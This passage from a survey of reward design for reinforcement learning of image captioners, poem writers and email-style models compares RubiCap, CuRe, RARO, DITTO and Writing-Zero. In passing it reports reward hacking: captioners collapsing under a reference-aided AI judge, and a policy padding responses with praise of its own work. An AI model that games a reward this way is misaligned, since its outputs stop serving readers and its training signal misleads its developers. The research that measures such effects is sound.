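The model that applies the checklist does not see the image, so it cannot tell whether a detail outside the criteria is true. A detail can become a requirement only if at least three of the five models agree on it, so the checklist includes errors that three share and omits correct details that fewer notice. Gemini also writes the criteria only once, for the starting model's mistakes, and they stay the same even if the policy stops omitting backpacks and starts inventing dogs. Huang and colleagues leave rewriting the criteria during training to later work because it would be slow and expensive.

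Writing them once costs about $628 for 50,000 images, or 1.3 cents each. The paper puts commercial human annotation at $5 to $10 per image.

### Checking a description claim by claim

A fixed list of questions or a checklist cannot cover everything a policy might invent. *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) starts with the policy's caption instead. Its method, CuRe, splits the caption into small claims and uses a large vision-language model to check each one against the video. It also splits a reference caption, written by Gemini 3.0 Pro, into claims and looks for matches between the two lists.

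Let C be the number of claims in the policy's caption and R the number in the reference. M is the number of supported claims that match the reference, and U is the number that the video supports but the reference lacks. The method calculates

precision = (M + 0.5U)/C

recall = (M + 0.5u)/(R + 0.5u),

where u is the smaller of U and R − M. In full, it does this separately for several categories of claim and averages the results. The reward is 0.7 times precision plus 0.3 times recall, with a penalty for excessive length. The cap on u matters because, without it, the policy raised its recall by listing correct but redundant details.

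To see what the formula encourages, suppose that the reference for the porch photograph makes three claims, about two children, a porch and backpacks, and that all claims count as one category.

| Claims in the caption | Precision | Recall | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| children, porch | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| children, porch, backpacks | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| children, porch, smiles (true, not in reference) | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
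| children, porch, dog (false) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Adding the dog lowers the reward most, as it should. Adding the smiles also lowers it, even though they are in the photograph, because a true claim that is missing from the reference counts as only half correct. The paper describes this as partial credit for extra detail, but when a caption's claims already match the reference, adding such detail slightly lowers the reward. The reward still favours what the reference's writer chose to mention, but not the writer's wording.

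Gao, Dong and colleagues compared this reward with a score for the whole caption, starting from the same 30-billion-parameter SFT model. Precision and recall in the table come from comparing events in the model's descriptions with those in reference descriptions. For a second set of videos, the last column gives the share of questions whose correct answer the caption contradicted.

| Training | Precision | Recall | Contradictions |
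|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 31.4 | 38.8 | 16.8% |
| score for the whole caption | 36.5 | 38.4 | 15.7% |
| claim precision only | 43.1 | 34.6 | 15.1% |
| claim recall only | 36.4 | 39.9 | 16.3% |
| CuRe | 48.2 | 36.3 | 13.8% |

The whole-caption score did not cause a collapse here, and it improved precision with almost no loss of recall. CuRe improved precision far more and cut contradictions further. Its recall fell, as one would expect from a reward that weights precision more than twice as heavily as recall and discourages details outside the reference. *CapRL++* instead gained coverage and lost precision, so CuRe and *CapRL++* suit different uses.

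CuRe needs a vision-language model with 235 billion parameters to check claims throughout training. Gao, Dong and colleagues say this requirement limited how many variations and repeated runs they could do. The checker's mistakes also directly affect the reward. If it misidentifies a shadow on the porch as a dog, the policy receives a reward for writing about a dog.

### What a reader wants from a caption

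People supply little of the data behind these newer rewards. Models write and answer the questions in *CapRL*, write the captions on which the criteria in *RubiCap* are based, and write the references and check the claims in CuRe. Human judgement enters indirectly through the data used to train those models, and again when people evaluate the results. This may be enough for questions of fact, such as whether the children are on a porch, because the answers don't depend on taste and a good model can check them thousands of times at low cost.

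Whether a caption is good also depends on its purpose. Someone who cannot see the photograph may want one sentence saying who is in it and what they are doing. A parent making an album may prefer "Ready for the first day of school", even though a text-only model could answer very few questions about the image from that caption. A newspaper needs the children's names. All three could reject a 500-word list of visible objects that earns a high reward for its detail.

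Tone has little influence on any of these rewards. A list of facts could earn full reward in *CapRL*, since the text-only model needs only the information. *RubiCap* gives phrasing the lowest of its three weights, and CuRe's main score depends on claims about what the video shows. Even CapArena's judging instructions, which ask the judge to imagine describing the image to a visually impaired person, tell it to ignore length and writing style. Giving style little or no weight makes the test of accuracy fairer but leaves out much of what readers notice.

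Human comparisons could supply the missing information, but only if raters know what the captions are for. Sharma and colleagues asked raters whether a caption was good for the image, which left each rater to imagine a reader. A developer could combine the two sources by having a model check the facts and asking people who use the captions to compare several accurate ones. Those people could then spend their time on judgements that a fact-checker cannot make.

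These rewards may also make captions less varied. If one way of listing details reliably lets the most questions be answered, maximising the reward favours using it every time. *CapRL* and *RubiCap* both criticise SFT for making captions less diverse, but their main experiments do not measure how much a policy's captions for the same image differ.

### One captioner, several rewards

Huang and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of reference-based and judgement-based rewards. They trained the same captioners with four different rewards, keeping the images and all other settings the same. An AI model produced the reference captions by editing the spoken descriptions of three human annotators. GPT-4.1 then compared each trained captioner's descriptions of 500 new images with those of its starting model. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained captioner, by the captioner's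 number of parameters.

| Reward | 7 billion | 3 billion | 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| overlap with the reference (ROUGE-L) | 59.6% | 54.0% | 52.2% |
| AI judge without the reference | 66.2% | 64.0% | 57.2% |
| AI judge with the reference | 67.2% | 7.8% | 9.0% |
| criteria for each image | 70.8% | 68.6% | 61.6% |

Of the rewards that avoided collapse at every captioner size, overlap was the weakest. On a second dataset, whose references came from GPT-4V, it made the smallest captioner worse, with a win rate of 40.8 per cent. Giving the judge a reference did not prevent reward hacking and may have encouraged it, since the judge without a reference did not produce the same collapse. The reason is unclear from the experiment.

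SFT on the human annotators' captions also did poorly, leaving the 7-billion-parameter model less likely to beat those captions than before training. SFT on captions from a larger model in the same family helped, which suggests that the human captions were too different from what the smaller model would write.

Three other AI judges also ranked the 7-billion-parameter *RubiCap* model first against larger models, its starting model and the human captions. The ranking therefore does not depend on one judge, which might favour captions from a model trained on other models' judgements. In a separate study, recruited human experts preferred *RubiCap*'s captions to those of every baseline.

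This comparison covers only some of the possible rewards. ROUGE-L is a fixed formula, and the earlier experiments with discriminators and planted errors showed that it poorly represents what a model can learn from references. The judgements came from AI models, not from people comparing the policy's captions. No published study appears to have trained one modern captioner both on a reward learned from references and on one learned from human comparisons, with equal annotator time for each and people judging the results. Sharma and colleagues came closest with human data, because they added ratings to a captioner trained on human-written web captions. But they used those captions only for SFT, so their experiment could not test a reward learned from them.

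## Poems and other open-ended writing

If a caption mentions a bus stop that isn't in the photograph, anyone can catch the error by looking. A poem about a father leaving home can't be checked this way, and two good poems on that subject may have almost nothing in common. Good poems are easy to collect, though, so a reward learned from them would be valuable if it measured more than whether a person or a model wrote the text.

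Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, tried to learn such a reward from about 40,000 English-language poems from the Poetry Foundation. GPT-5 wrote a short prompt to fit each poem, and the original poem served as the demonstration. Their method, RARO, uses one language model in two roles. As the policy, it reads the prompt, plans and writes a poem. As the critic, it reads the prompt with the published poem and the policy's poem side by side, reasons about them, and either picks one or declares a tie. The verdict determines both rewards:

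| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| published poem | 1 | 0 |
| tie | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| policy's poem | 0 | 1 |

The model trains as policy and critic at once, using GRPO with a small KL penalty. Half of the critic's pairs come from a store of all the policy's past answers. This keeps the critic from forgetting earlier mistakes, as Ma and colleagues' pool of old comparisons does.

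### Pairs and ties

An ordinary discriminator classifies one text at a time, and its classifications get closer to random guesses as the policy improves. A pairwise critic is also given the expert's answer to the same prompt, so it can compare the two. When Cai and colleagues gave the critic single answers instead, the policy's rewards became much noisier.

Allowing ties removes more of the noise. Suppose the policy writes 16 answers to a prompt, of which 15 are as good as the expert's and one is bad. If the critic labels the good ones ties, they all earn 0.6 and the bad one earns 0, so training lowers the probability of the bad one. If the critic has to pick a winner, its picks for the good answers will be random. About half of them will then earn 0 as well, and training will lower their probability too.

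The reward the critic gets for declaring a tie determines how sure it must be before it picks an answer. If it is 52 per cent sure which answer is the expert's, picking that answer earns 0.52 on average. In the mathematics experiments a tie earned the critic 0.55, so a tie was the better choice in such a case, and the critic learned to declare ties about 70 per cent of the time. For poems a tie earned only 0.5, so the critic did better to pick an answer whenever it was even slightly more than 50 per cent sure.

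Pairs and ties reduce the noise, but a policy that fully matched the expert would still get nothing but ties and learn nothing more.

The researchers tested the parts of the method on DeepMath, a collection of mathematics problems, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The full method solved 41.3 per cent of the problems. Without ties it solved 38.6 per cent, and without pairing 36.9 per cent, barely more than the 35.7 per cent for SFT. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the benefit of ties is uncertain. Without the store of old answers it solved 35.4 per cent. In that run, the critic's reward swung widely and the critic eventually labelled everything a tie.

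These results may not carry over to poems, which give the critic no comparable answer to work out. An expert's answer to a mathematics problem is correct, so the critic can identify it by working through the problem, and learning to recognise the expert largely means learning to check answers. On a number puzzle where answers are easy to check, RARO solved 54.4 per cent of problems, close to the 57.7 per cent from training with an automatic checker.

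### Results for poems

GPT-5 compared the policy's poems with the published ones for 256 new prompts and scored the policy's poems separately. In the table, iterative DPO means three rounds of DPO on pairs in which the published poem is always labeled as preferred over the model's.

| Training | Win rate, 1.5 billion parameters | Win rate, 3 billion | Win rate, 7 billion | Score out of 100, 7 billion |
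|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 54.0 |
| SFT | 2.3% | 2.3% | 5.9% | 65.4 |
| iterative DPO | 0.0% | 6.6% | 5.1% | 66.5 |
| RARO | 7.8% | 17.2% | 25.0% | 77.3 |

RARO's lead is large and grows with model size. Iterative DPO also learned from pairs of expert and model poems, so the pairs do not explain the lead. But it trained on only one model poem per prompt in each round, while RARO kept sampling new ones. RARO's policy also planned before writing. Planning alone does not seem to be enough, because SFT on poems with added explanations won only 5.1 per cent of comparisons at 7 billion parameters.

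GPT-5 wrote the prompts and was the only judge of the poems, and its test closely resembles the comparison that the policy had trained to win. None of the models, which had at most 7 billion parameters, trained on human comparisons, so the experiment cannot show whether paying people to compare poems would have worked better.

There are also signs that the critic was a weaker judge of poetry than the win rates suggest. The researchers used it to run a knockout tournament among several of the policy's answers. At 7 billion parameters, this raised accuracy in mathematics from 57.5 to 68.4 per cent, but the win rate for poems stayed at 25.0 per cent and the score rose by only about 2 points. Rewards also fluctuated during training on poems, and the researchers say that the critic may prefer very different answers at different stages. In one critique printed in the paper, the critic picks a poem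 partly for "a more static and inventive feeling".

### One person's emails

For some writing, resemblance to the demonstrator is the whole aim. Someone who wants help with email usually wants the result to sound like them. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, describe a method called DITTO that needs fewer than ten examples of a person's writing. It starts with a short round of SFT on them and then repeats these steps:

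1. The model writes several drafts for each prompt that the person answered.
2. A program builds pairs. In 70 per cent, the person's text beats a current draft. In 20 per cent, it beats a draft from an earlier round, and in 10 per cent, a later draft beats an earlier one.
3. The model trains on these pairs with DPO.

Automatically preferring the demonstration to the model's output is safer here than in Breakout or summarisation, because a model can hardly sound more like a particular person than that person does.

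In the user study, 16 people each chose four email tasks and supplied two example emails for each of two tasks. They could start from a GPT-4 draft and often changed nearly half of it. They then compared emails for the other two tasks without knowing which method had produced each one, making 320 comparisons in all. DITTO and SFT used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

| Method | Comparisons won |
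|---|---|
| DITTO | 68.8% |
| SFT on the person's examples | 55.5% |
| GPT-4 with the examples in its prompt | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 with a prompt the person wrote and refined | 46.9% |
| GPT-4 with the task alone | 27.3% |

This is better evidence than an AI judge's verdict, because the people judging were the ones whose style the model was meant to learn. But the group was small and included many doctoral students who were used to prompting language models. Even they got worse results by describing what they wanted than by giving examples of it.

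One of the paper's authors also provided four demonstrations and then labelled 500 pairs of drafts. When the drafts came from the original model, DPO performed worse than DITTO did with the four demonstrations, even when DPO used all 500 pairs. When the drafts came from a model already trained on the demonstrations with SFT, DPO would have needed more than 500 pairs to match DITTO. The original model's drafts were so far from the author's style that choosing between two of them conveyed little about that style. These results support collecting demonstrations before comparisons, though one person's labels are weak evidence.

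Shaikh and colleagues found that running DITTO for more than six rounds made the results worse, probably because the model overfitted. Some models trained with DITTO also lost other abilities and answered programming requests by saying that they had no idea how to write code.

### Checklists learned from expert prose

AI judges could supply a reward without new human data, but they often judge writing poorly. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed sections from published computer science papers and had GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 write replacements. The same two models preferred the replacements to the originals 63.5 to 84.6 per cent of the time, and a checklist written by GPT-5.6 favoured the replacements every time. Training on either the models' preferences or the checklist would therefore have moved a model further from expert writing.

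To fix this, the researchers learned the checklist from expert texts. One model writes a checklist for each task, following a general set of instructions. Another revises those instructions so that expert texts score further above a model's, and it must do so for "genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells". The checklists shifted from rewarding coverage of as much of the paper as possible to rewarding careful selection and economy.

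For fiction, the researchers trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to continue passages from out-of-copyright books. On a scale where the book's actual continuation scores 10, training raised the model's score from 2.8 to 8.2. The best of the other models, Claude 5 Opus, scored 6.8. The test used the same learned checklists as the training, but a different judge. In a blind comparison, the researchers themselves preferred the trained model to the original model by 19 to 1.

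The checklists also failed to detect that the trained model wrote much longer sentences, which a reader would notice. Its sentences averaged 27 words, compared with 17 for the human authors and 13 for the original model. A small program that rewarded closeness to the human text in sentence length, punctuation and similar features reduced the average to 20 without lowering the checklist score. Such features are a poor measure of quality, but they can help limit how far a policy's style drifts.

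### Pairs that nobody judged

RARO, DITTO and the learned checklists all use pairs of texts, as methods that learn from preferences do. When one text in a pair is a demonstration, the method treats it as the better one because of who wrote it, without anyone comparing the two.

The difference between learning from demonstrations and learning from preferences matters most when the policy does well. Suppose its poem is better than the published one in half of all pairs. A RARO critic that always picked the better poem would earn an average reward of 0.5, while one that always picked the published poem would earn 1. Training therefore teaches the critic to pick the published poem even when the policy's poem is better, whereas a human rater would pick the better one. The paired format makes the reward easier to learn, but it adds no information about which text people would prefer.

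Human judgement enters these methods through the choice of demonstrations. Someone decided that the poems were worth publishing, and Li, Jin and colleagues learned their fiction checklists from writers with credentials such as Pulitzer and Nobel prizes. In their test of how much this selection matters, the best human papers beat GPT-5.6 by an average of 1.39 points on a checklist learned from well-written papers, while the weakest beat it by only 0.37. A checklist learned from low-quality demonstrations would therefore probably do little to improve a strong model.

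### Creative writing trained on preferences

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, started from 200,000 in-house pairs of texts at Alibaba with recorded preferences, of which 30,000 concerned writing, and filtered these to about 10,000. They then trained a judge that writes out principles for the task, criticises both texts and scores each from 0 to 10. They rewarded the judge for giving the preferred text the higher score.

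To train the policy, the program samples a group of responses to a prompt and picks one at random as a temporary reference. Each response that the judge scores above the reference gets a reward of 1, and the rest get −1. Because the reference comes from the current policy, it gets better as the policy improves, and no expert text limits how good the policy can become.

The judge agreed with the recorded preferences on 57.5 per cent of one set of in-house pairs and 54.8 per cent of another, while an ordinary reward model trained on all 200,000 pairs agreed on 64.7 and 62.8 per cent. Yet the policy trained with the judge scored 3.84 on an in-house test, compared with 2.83 for the policy trained with the reward model and 1.23 for the starting model. The reward model's policy sometimes produced gibberish, though it scored higher on a public writing benchmark (8.87 to 8.29). Explanation and praise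 of its own work took up 22 per cent of its average response, compared with 4 per cent for the judge's policy. The two policies were also trained with different algorithms, so the judge may not account for all of the differences between them.

Human evaluators then compared models that had gone through SFT first. Across 166 prompts, they rated the model trained with the judge better than SFT alone 47 times, worse 13 times and about the same 106 times. They rated it better than the model trained with the ordinary reward model 28 times, worse 18 times and about the same 120 times. The second difference could be due to chance.

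Reward models often seem to be inaccurate when the choice is a matter of taste. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested them on 1,800 human preferences between pieces of creative writing that were matched for length and had no factual or grammatical errors. Ordinary reward models did little better than chance. Judges that write out their reasoning did better, but the accuracy of both kinds varied widely between genres. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) reports that a judge trained on stories agreed with human judgements of creativity 68 per cent of the time, and that a policy trained with this judge wrote better stories than Gemini 2.5 Pro. People's comparisons therefore contain information about taste, but reward models have so far learned only part of it.

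### Variety

Neither RARO nor *Writing-Zero* measures how much a policy's texts for the same prompt differ. A policy that answered every request for a poem about a father leaving with the same excellent poem could do well in both sets of tests.

Other studies disagree about how preference training affects variety in creative writing. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) followed one family of models from the base model through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, and found that this training narrows the themes, emotions and style of their fiction. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) found that preference training increased the variety of words and sentence structures in creative writing but reduced both in programming. Both findings could be true, since a model can vary its wording while telling the same kind of story.

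Developers can also reward variety directly. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) sample a pool of responses and form training pairs in which a good but rare response is preferred to a poor but common one. They report 74.6 per cent more diversity in stories, with win rates similar to those of standard methods. *Creative Priming* (2026) describes a related reward that multiplies each response's quality by its diversity. A poem with a quality of 0.9 but a diversity of only 0.1, because it resembles the others in its group, gets a reward of 0.09, while a more unusual poem with a quality of 0.7 and a diversity of 0.5 gets 0.35.

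Demonstrations might preserve variety without a separate diversity bonus, because a discriminator can penalise whatever the policy overuses. *Right in the Right Way* reports more diverse outputs from combining a discriminator with an automatic check of the answer, but poems have no such check. RARO's critic receives only one of the policy's poems at a time, so it cannot detect when the policy repeats a poem for the same prompt.
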